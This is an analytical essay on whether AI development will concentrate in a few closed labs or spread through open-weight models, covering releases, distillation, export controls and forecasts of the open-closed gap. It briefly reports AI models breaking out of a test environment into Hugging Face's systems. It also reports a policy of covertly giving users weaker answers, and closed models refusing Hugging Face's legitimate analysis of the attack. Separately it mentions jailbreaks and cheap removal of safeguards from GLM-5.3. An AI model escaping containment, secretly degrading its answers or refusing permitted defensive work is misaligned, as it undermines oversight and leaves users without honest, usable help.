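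Thousands of companies build agents on a few labs' models. This has spread the work of deployment and some of the profit, but each company remains dependent on its lab unless it can replace the model. A company that has already tested its agent on a downloaded model can keep working if it loses its supplier. That fallback isn't available to a company selling the newest model's ability to finish a day-long programming job.

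## Cases: decisions to release, restrict or withhold models

An agent deployer can fall back on a downloaded model only if a developer has published one that is good enough. Whether developers do so depends on more than cost. Companies that could easily publish a leading model have kept theirs closed, Meta has changed course twice, and governments now influence who may use which models.

### Meta's reversals and the Western releases

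When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in an open letter. He wrote that Apple's control of the iPhone had constrained Meta's apps, and that he did not want Meta's AI products to depend on a competitor in the same way. He also expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run.

A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious, saying Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025). Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes this as a pivot, but according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family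 would include open models.

He kept the promise within six months. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an open version with 816 billion weights, under a licence that lets many, but not all, developers use it for free. Meta says it gave this version extra safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Meta may also have had less to protect by October, when several other companies had better models.

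In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, so the free models posed little threat to its sales.

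In 2026 Thinking Machines published its Inkling models, Mistral published Large 4, and Amazon published Ergo. Amazon (2026) says customers asked for open weights so they could run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Amazon also tested Ergo and rival models on private tasks drawn from its own businesses.

| Model | Weights | Software tasks | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
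| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 78.7% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 65.4% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6% | 13.1% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Open | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 39.4% | 7.5% |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 28.1% | 1.2% |

Amazon chose these tasks, so the comparison probably favors Ergo over the other open models. Even so, Ergo is far behind the closed models on very long tasks, which customers pay the most for. None of these Western companies has yet released an open model that could take much of that business.

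### How giving weights away can pay

Companies can profit from a free product by selling what people need to use it, a strategy economists call commoditizing a complement. If models become cheap, people buy more of these other products. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) applies the idea to open weights. Nvidia's interest in open models fits this pattern, and a cloud owner similarly gains by renting out more servers. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Amazon sells access to Ergo, which anyone can download, through its cloud and is previewing a faster version on its own chips. Only Amazon can sell Ergo on those chips at the faster version's speed of 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service.

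For a company that already has a model, publishing the weights makes money if

profit from extra sales of complements + licence fees > profit lost on sales of access

The cost of training is excluded here because the company has already paid it. Meta was in roughly this position in 2024, since it needed Llama for its own apps anyway. Meta now sells access to Muse through an API, so it has more to lose by giving the model away.

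A company that trains a model only to give it away also has to recover the training cost. Suppose a cloud owner spends $500 million on training and keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of hosting revenue. It needs $1.25 billion in extra revenue to break even. But rivals can host the same weights, so if the owner wins only a quarter of the new business, the model has to generate $5 billion in hosting revenue across the industry. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a model trained two years later has to generate about $61 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

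The motive therefore weakens as frontier training gets more expensive, unless the company needs the model for its own use or can accept a cheaper one that trails the frontier. Companies can recover some of the cost through licences like Kimi K3's. Small developers have the hardest time. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that only the most successful open models get any adoption, and expects many smaller builders to move to a niche or change their business plan.

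Dean Ball worries that open weights will destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market replies that he cannot hold both that the frontier is valuable and that free models will ruin it, because customers who value it will keep paying. But a frontier model can be well worth its price and still fail to earn back its training cost before a free model catches up. In the earlier pricing example, a better open model reduced a closed developer's earnings on hard jobs from $2 billion to $800 million, although customers still valued the closed model and paid for it.

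### Why Chinese labs publish their best models

Chinese labs have some of the same motives and a few of their own. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, list lower training costs, national prestige and the wish to undermine American labs' revenue among the reasons. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, startups also want the kind of attention DeepSeek won, which helps attract investors and recruits, and they are short of chips. A lab without enough chips to train its next model and serve all its potential users gives up less by letting other companies host the current one.

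If that is right, American limits on chip exports have helped to spread open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) also describes openness as a response to the chip shortage, and adds that it gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

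The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes Chinese labs' open releases as part of a state strategy to make other countries dependent on China. It cites a government directive to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", state investment in labs that lose a lot of money, and licences that have begun to charge large users. These facts fit the committee's account, but startups everywhere lose money to win customers and charge them later. Open releases currently serve both the labs' commercial interests and the government's political aims, so it is impossible to tell from the releases alone which matters more.

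Alibaba remains in this group, although for a while it seemed likely to leave. It offered Qwen2.5-Max and then Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, only through its own service. But BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, so it has the same reason as Amazon to publish.

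The Chinese government may limit these releases. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged a Shanghai conference to encourage open source. But he also used the speech to call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers can freely publish basic models, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay inside China. Such a system could slow the spread of frontier capability more than any US government action, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

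### Keeping the strongest models back

Anthropic gave only selected security defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview because it feared what attackers would do with the model. The public instead got Fable 5, which Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* describes as a limited version of Mythos. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to a group of approved organizations. Holding Mythos back gave defenders a head start of five to six months, judging by how soon the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks.

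Withholding a model also has commercial benefits. Competitors can't train on the outputs of a model they can't query, and a lab whose staff use its best model before anyone else may build the next one faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a lab is acting from caution and how much from self-interest. But a lab that withholds a model also gives up revenue while it owes its suppliers enormous sums. Anthropic put a version of Mythos on general sale within about two months, which suggests that labs will find it hard to withhold their best models for long.

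### Action against distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three, but the House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations also found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models.

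A lab can close such accounts, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that his company can often identify them only after a lot of distillation has taken place, and he asked policymakers for help (TNW, 2026). In October Anthropic added technical barriers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Agent software sometimes edits that history to save space, so the restriction may also inconvenience honest developers.

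Earlier in the year, Anthropic went further with a policy that let Claude give worse answers, without saying so, to users who appeared to be training a competing model. It reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. Deployers can't evaluate a model if they can't tell a weak answer from a deliberately weakened one, so even people who think Anthropic is entitled to protect its work have reason to object to the policy.

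More than 270 companies and organizations have signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks governments to separate unlawful extraction from ordinary distillation. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because both use the same technique. They differ in the contract, who the customer is and sometimes the scale.

### An export order for a hosted model

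The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, loosening and tightening the rules several times. It has been slower to restrict the models themselves. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 controlled the export of some model weights, but only those of closed models, according to an article in Just Security. The Trump administration withdrew that rule four months later.

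The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline treated a foreign national's use of a hosted model as an export, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

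At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5, without a detailed explanation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It says it had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and warns that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier release. Bove (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of June and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

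### The American debate over a ban

Kimi K3 appeared two weeks later and turned Washington's attention to open models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays a report that officials were weighing security warnings, limits on government purchases, and adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations to which Americans may not export without a licence. The article says that listing the labs would effectively block American access to their technology. That seems doubtful, because GLM's developer, Z.ai, is already on the list and its models still accounted for a meaningful share of the traffic on Vercel's gateway in July.

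Restrictions on companies that host models would have more effect. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but few of them own enough hardware to run K3. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions were "on the table". If American cloud companies stopped offering K3, most small American deployers would lose access to it, while large firms could keep running it on their own servers.

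The industry's open letter was a response to these plans. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of revenue predicts its position, with chip and cloud companies in favor of open weights and closed labs more skeptical. Nvidia and Microsoft fit this pattern by signing, as does Anthropic, which did not sign. OpenAI and Google also signed even though they mostly sell closed models, but signing commits them to very little.

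Anthropic did not ask for a ban on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that its CEO, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In his post for Anthropic, he asked instead for stricter chip controls and rigorous testing before release.

By mid-October the government had not listed more Chinese labs over distillation or banned their models, according to Zhou. Congress has mostly tried to promote American alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee's first recommendation is also to build an American alternative. The committee compares Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that American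 telephone companies bought because it was cheap and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace.

### Whether testing rules would favor large firms

Other bills pending in Congress would have the government test or approve advanced models before release. Critics often say such rules protect large companies, because only they can afford to comply. This is correct for a rule that covers everybody. If testing costs $10 million per model, it adds 2% to the cost of a $500 million training run, but that $10 million is about twice what DeepSeek reported spending on V3's final run.

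Lawmakers usually exempt smaller developers from rules on frontier models. California's SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. DeepSeek-V3 and Marin's donated training run each used well under a tenth of that compute. Open-source developers still fought the bill, partly because they feared liability for what other people did with their models, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which California passed a year later, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval to release a model.

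With such an exemption, a rule that delays releases could help followers. A two-month wait would deprive a leader of some of its most profitable months with a new model, but wouldn't apply to an exempt developer. The rule would be hardest on a rich company that publishes weights, such as Meta or Amazon. Such a company would be large enough to need approval, and a regulator would have reason to hold it to a higher standard because a published model can't be corrected once people have downloaded it.

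Exemptions by size also leave a gap. The House committee reports that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, and anyone who does this is a very small developer by any measure of cost. Once a powerful model is public, a threshold therefore can't both spare small firms and cover everyone able to produce a dangerous model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor for open weights. Safe harbors normally protect developers from liability if they meet set conditions, so the effect on small developers would depend on how expensive those conditions were.

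### The case for fewer developers

The main safety argument for concentration is that a government can supervise a handful of companies, and those companies can correct their models after release. The order of June 2026, whatever its merits, is evidence for this, because two models were out of use worldwide within hours of a single letter. No such order could withdraw GLM-5.3, because its weights have been released. The open letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

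The House committee also cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source security-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. The case shows that attackers use open models, but these attacks might have succeeded without one, since criminals have also misused closed models.

Closed labs can cause harm themselves. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Hugging Face incident partly supports them, since closed weights did not prevent it. But OpenAI could at least stop its own models, which nobody could have done for copies running on other people's machines.

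The same incident is the best evidence that open models help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze records of the attack, commercial closed models refused the work as a security risk, so it used an open model on its own hardware. A lab could instead verify defenders and give them special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. That would help the organizations a lab thinks of in advance, but the next company attacked may not be one of them.

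Amodei doubts that openness favors defenders in every field. He fears that in biology an attacker could quickly use a capable model's help to make a weapon, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute. Open models have followed closed ones within months, which can be enough time to repair software but is far too short to prepare a biological defense. One lab's restraint would therefore achieve little in biology unless the followers also held back. Amodei wants testing to determine how dangerous each model is, which seems better than assuming one answer for all fields.

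### The case against concentrated control

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable terrible attacks, but he considers concentrated power a comparable danger. He compares AI to railways and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy, and says that "good intentions are not a governance system". The June order supports both his case and the opposing one. It made a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people unavailable in one evening, based on evidence the public could not see, and users could not appeal.

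Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. People who prefer a few closed labs can answer that such a process, together with competition between the labs, would control abuses of power without making dangerous models public. That is a fair reply, but the United States does not yet have such a process. Until it does, customers who can switch to an open model have some protection.

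Open weights protect users better than they protect competition at the frontier. Someone who downloads K3 can keep using it but has no say in how Moonshot trains its successor. A company with a million chips can also still run far more copies than anyone else. Konwinski, who does not ask for openness at all costs, proposes a research commons that would give scientists large amounts of computing power and access to leading models, so they could study and build them without joining a closed lab.

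Researchers rely on open models because they can inspect and change the weights, which a paid service doesn't allow. Lambert recalls that scientists in both America and China used to run their experiments on Llama, and that Qwen has since replaced it. Much of this work doesn't need the newest model, so a rule that delayed the release of the most dangerous models would hinder research less than a ban on open weights.

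An article in Just Security argues that restricting American open models would mainly push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. This is a strong argument against a ban, because universities and governments that can't afford closed models would still need something to build on. It is a weaker argument against testing, because these institutions could still download the American models that passed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accordingly wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Another writer in Tech Policy Press opposes both banning and exempting open models, and would require every developer to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes its weights.

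## How far ahead anyone can forecast this

How strictly to treat open models depends partly on how good they will be in five or ten years. People have been trying to predict this since 2023, and some of their predictions are now old enough to check.

### Predictions that have come due

In April 2023 a Google engineer told his colleagues that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that keeps competitors out. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau. Meta's first Llama model had leaked in early March, and within weeks outsiders had trained it to follow instructions and got it running on a laptop. Sernau concluded that open models would eventually overtake closed ones.

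Much of his case rested on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to retrain a model. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

new *W* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a *d* × *d* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*, so training adjusts 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, that is about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An adaptation cost around $100, and people could stack one on another. Sernau expected many people improving small models every day to make faster progress than a few companies retraining giant ones.

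| Sernau's claim | What followed |
|---|---|
| Anyone can adapt and run a model cheaply | True, and more so each year |
| Technical secrets will not last | Mostly true: DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| The best open models are already nearly indistinguishable from ChatGPT | False: by SemiAnalysis's tests, open models first matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 |
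| Small models improved quickly will beat giant ones | False at the frontier: Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights |
| People won't pay for a restricted model if a free one is comparable | Doubtful: OpenAI and Anthropic together take in over $100 billion a year |
| Meta is the one clear winner | False: researchers moved from Llama to Qwen |

The claim of near-parity relied on weak tests. One used GPT-4 to judge the answers, a method Sernau called suspect. In another, more than half of the responses favored the open model or expressed no preference, which could happen even if ChatGPT was clearly better. Sernau was partly right about building on existing models, since OpenAI made o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series from the same base, but it spent far more than $100 on the training. He gave no date for his main prediction, that open models will "eventually" win, so nobody can prove it wrong.

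Sam Altman made nearly the opposite prediction that June on a visit to India, in reply to Rajan Anandan, whom Zee News describes as a former Google vice president for the region. Anandan asked whether three very good engineers with $10 million, not $100 million, could build something substantial, according to Analytics Drift. DailyAI quotes Altman as saying it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", though he added that it was their job to try anyway.

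Altman was right about the team in the question. No group of that size is known to have trained a frontier model, and MiniMax, which trails the frontier, spent $141 million on research compute alone. But his answer became outdated for models at any fixed level of ability. By December 2024, $10 million would have paid for DeepSeek-V3's final training run about twice over, though not for the research behind it, and V3 was much better than the GPT-4 that OpenAI was selling in 2023. In February 2025 Altman said people had taken his remark out of context, and that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was still expensive (Storyboard18).

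TIME reported in November 2024 that Epoch AI had found the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B had taken 16 months to match the first GPT-4, and the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the lag in Epoch AI's report as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and says Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly.

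The gap did narrow soon afterwards, but because of DeepSeek rather than Meta. Meta published Llama 4 as expected, and SemiAnalysis blames it for ending the momentum that DeepSeek's R1 had given open models. Part of the apparent narrowing comes from a change of method. Epoch AI later calculated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, which includes much of the period its earlier report covered. Comparing the "one year" of 2024 with the "four months" of 2026 therefore overstates the progress.

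### A line that reached zero on 3 December

Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the most precise prediction, half as a joke, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin plotted how far open models trailed on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the points, extended forward from June 2026, reached zero around 3 December.

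On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, well above the predicted zero. This is not an exact test of the prediction, because he used the Progress Index, a related measure from the same company.

Dborin had already explained why the trend line might fail. When Dborin repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months, with almost no trend. Open models' lag on coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown moderately. The average came somewhat closer to Raschka's figure than the trend line did, but still missed it by nearly two months.

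Other series show how much a forecast depends on the data points chosen. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same Intelligence Index as Dborin but gives one lag for each open model that set a new record. The lag peaks at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and is 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A line through those two models reaches zero in the spring of 2027, several months after Dborin's date. *How far behind are open models?*, the comparison of public and private benchmarks, instead finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, a month after the peak in the other series, and has grown since.

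A trend line that shows the lag shrinking toward zero is also doubtful, because copying a leader's model always takes some time. The lag should level off unless open developers start leading. SemiAnalysis's claim that catch-up time halves with each era has the same weakness. It implies a catch-up time of about 2.4 months for the next era, which nobody can test until people agree that a new era has begun.

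### Three futures from one measurement

Even a correct forecast of the lag would not tell us how much less open models can do than closed ones, because that also depends on the pace of progress. By Mozilla's estimate, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months let closed models complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If progress sped up until the length of task that models can complete doubled every two months, and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to 2^(4.4/2), or 4.6. When closed models can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, open models would have the same success rate on tasks of about seven hours in the first case and 2.6 hours in the second. A firm that wants to hand over nearly a full day's work could use an open model only in the first case.

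If open models instead kept to the faster doubling time of 3.9 months that Mozilla fits for them, and closed models kept to 5.5, the ratio after *t* months would be

2^(4.4/5.5 − *t*(1/3.9 − 1/5.5))

which falls to 1 after 10.7 months, or in about August 2027.

| Closed models' time horizon divided by open models' | September 2026 | 6 months later | 12 months later | 5 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
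| Lag stays at 4.4 months, doubling time stays at 5.5 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Lag stays at 4.4 months, doubling time drops to 2 | 1.74 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Both fitted trends continue | 1.74 | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

In the last row, open models can complete tasks 13 times as long as those closed models can complete. This is hard to believe because open developers learn so much from the closed labs, but the first year's numbers would not rule it out.

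The data are too imprecise to distinguish the first row from the third quickly. METR describes the confidence intervals on its time horizons as "still very wide". If each model's horizon could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the two errors are independent, the ratio between an open model's horizon and a closed model's could be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. A measured ratio of 1.5 in March 2027 would then fit a constant lag, a closing gap or even parity.

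The doubling times are just as fragile. Over 18 months, a horizon that doubles every 3.9 months grows about 25-fold, and one that doubles every 5.5 months grows about 10-fold. If the trend were drawn through only two models released 18 months apart, misjudging one model's horizon by a factor of 2.5 would be enough to turn the slower trend into the faster one. Using more models reduces this problem, but few open models set records, and their developers often train them in similar ways.

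### Experts and forecasting questions

There appears to be no published expert survey on how many companies will train frontier models in five or ten years, or on how far open models will trail them by then. Forecasting sites may have such questions. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which AI experts split over whether to ban future open models that could help people create weapons of mass destruction. The poll doesn't show what those experts predict, since someone who wants a ban may still expect open models to flourish.

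A useful forecasting question needs to define terms that people usually leave vague. One example could be "How many companies will have publicly released a model within five points of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 1 December 2031?" It would also need rules for whether two labs with the same owner count as one company, and for what happens if Epoch AI stops publishing the index.

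*Dream machine* (2026) predicts that by 2031 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will no longer dominate as they did in May 2026. It also predicts that open-weight models will build on one another and that governments in countries such as France, India and Japan will pay for national models. Its author is less confident in this view than in the book's five other predictions, and is least sure of the timing.

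The book predicts a market like that of cloud computing in 2024, with several large suppliers and many smaller ones. Lambert makes the same comparison when he predicts an oligopoly. Three companies take 63% of cloud revenue, so the two forecasts are closer than they sound. An AI market like this could be described as either the end of a monopoly or concentration.

### Mainframes, power stations and the web

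People who forecast over ten years often fall back on history, and history supplies a precedent for every outcome.

In the 1960s computers were room-sized mainframes, and IBM sold most of them. Microprocessors made computers cheap enough to put on a desk. Most office work needed only modest computing power, so people had little reason to keep sharing a large machine. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers could buy the same parts, so competition cut PC makers' profits and power shifted to Intel and Microsoft.

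Around 1900 many American factories ran their own generators, but over the following decades most switched to buying power from utilities. Large turbines were more efficient, and a utility could keep them busy by serving trams in the morning, factories during the day and homes in the evening. Sharing AI hardware offers similar savings. If a chip costs $2 an hour and its owner uses it 10% of the time, each useful hour costs $20. A hosting company that keeps the same chip busy 60% of the time pays $3.33 per useful hour.

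The web began with standards that let anyone publish a page. Publishing stayed open, but most people came to find pages through Google, talk to friends on Facebook and install apps from Apple or Google. Mozilla's report draws a more hopeful lesson, because open-source developers kept Microsoft from controlling how people reached the web. Mozilla's Firefox did break the dominance of Microsoft's browser, but Google's Chrome later became dominant, even though most of its code is open source. Sernau cited Chrome and Android as proof that Google could gain power by giving software away. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, so a hopeful precedent is to be expected.

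| Precedent | What spread | What concentrated | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Ownership of computers | Processors and operating systems | People run good-enough models themselves, and profits move to another layer |
| Electric utilities | Use of electricity | Generation | Anyone can build on AI, but large data centers run it |
| The web | Publishing | Search, social networks and app stores | Anyone can build an agent, but a few companies control access to customers |

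Which precedent fits depends on disputed facts about AI. Personal computers are a good guide if most users eventually gain little from a better model. That may be true for sorting invoices, but perhaps not for research or security. Utilities are a good guide to the cost of running models, but unlike electricity, models differ in quality from one provider to another. Utilities also became monopolies partly because a second set of wires would have been wasteful, whereas many customers can reach a second AI model by changing a line of code. The web's history is most relevant if AI products develop the network effects they have mostly lacked so far.

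The precedents can also all be right, because each describes a different part of the industry. They are least helpful about training frontier models, because an AI model can help its owner design a better one in a way that a generator can't. Each of these changes took roughly two decades or more, so someone who picked the right precedent in 2026 could still be badly wrong about 2031.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

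A lab that uses its best model to develop the next one could pull away from everyone who has only a weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues work out when such a process would keep accelerating without more people or more compute. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Research accelerates by itself if

*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ × *ε*₃ > 1

The first elasticity, *ε*₁, measures how the stock of existing methods affects the rate at which researchers find improvements. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The other two describe the loop through AI. The elasticity *ε*₃ measures how much a model's capability rises as methods improve, and *ε*₂ measures how much a more capable model speeds up the search for further improvements.

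If, for illustration, *ε*₁ is 0.4 and *ε*₃ is 0.5, then an *ε*₂ of 1 gives a sum of 0.9, and the growth rate gradually falls. If *ε*₂ is 1.4 instead, the sum is 1.1, and each round of improvement makes the next one proportionally faster. This acceleration may not last, because the elasticities can fall again when researchers run short of data or experimental compute.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate from current data that the threshold is a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. The estimate is rough because it starts from reports of how much faster engineers work with AI.

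A lab doesn't need to reach that threshold to gain an advantage. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos three and a half months before the public got a similar model. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of about four points. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, the lab's researchers would be 1.09⁴ = 1.41 times as productive as they would be with the best public model. At 15% per point, the figure would be 1.75 times. If experiments are the bottleneck, progress would speed up by less than this, but the leading labs also have the most compute for experiments.

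Followers would still get some of the benefit, because they can use the leaders' public models for their own research and many of the leaders' methods leak. Several closed labs might also speed up together, which would strengthen the existing oligopoly without creating a monopoly. But a leader with a strong internal model has a reason to delay selling it or not sell it at all, and followers then couldn't use it for research or distill it into their own models.

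In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that the gains from AI research assistants were noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Their effect is therefore the development most likely to make a five-year forecast wrong. Within ten years, these assistants might have settled the question in favor of one or a few labs, or run into limits that let others catch up.

One lab extending its lead over the other closed labs through several successive releases would be a better warning sign than faster progress across the industry, which more compute could also produce. This would be especially true if the lab also waited longer to sell its best models. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish the share of their technical advances that AI produces, which would help outsiders see the process. They also warn that AI might improve quickly at research benchmarks without improving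 as much at other work. In that case, a lab could pull far ahead in AI research while its customers noticed little difference.

### Slower growth in compute

The leading labs' compute will probably grow more slowly within a few years, once they have taken over most of the chips that others might have used. That would favor concentration at first. Later, small developers would still catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, but they would get fewer new methods from the leaders' experiments.

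Slower progress would also distort the usual measure of the gap, which is how many months open models lag behind the frontier. If open models stay 8 points behind while the frontier gains 14 points a year, the lag is about seven months. If the frontier slows to 7 points a year, the lag grows to nearly 14 months. Journalists could then report that open models had fallen much further behind, even though the difference in ability had not changed.

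Whether OpenAI meets its expansion plans will help show if the slowdown has arrived. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that an internal OpenAI forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025. A result far below 12 would suggest a slowdown. There was little sign of one in autumn 2026, when Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power had just doubled in a single quarter.

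### Chinese chips

Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs, which have far less compute than their American rivals. If Chinese factories could make enough good AI chips, those labs could train larger models and run more experiments. That should shorten the lag of open models, provided the labs kept publishing their weights.

They have a long way to go. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 study of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Its computing capacity is only 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. If the largest American site grows *g* times a year and the largest Chinese site grows *h* times, the Chinese site catches up after

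ln(1/0.07) / ln(*h*/*g*)

years. Suppose *g* is 2.5. If *h* is 4, catching up takes 5.7 years, but if *h* is 3, it takes almost 15. A moderate change in an unknown growth rate thus moves the date from just outside a five-year forecast to well beyond a ten-year one. One site is also an imperfect proxy for a country, and Chinese labs can rent compute abroad or use smuggled chips.

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production. It is much less certain about the longer run. Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese lab Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

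More Chinese-made chips could strengthen the Chinese labs that now supply most of the best open models, but also give them less reason to publish their weights. The chip shortage is probably one reason they publish now, and they would give up more by publishing if they could serve all their customers themselves. Two early signs would be whether a leading Chinese model is trained entirely on domestic chips, and whether its developer then publishes the weights.
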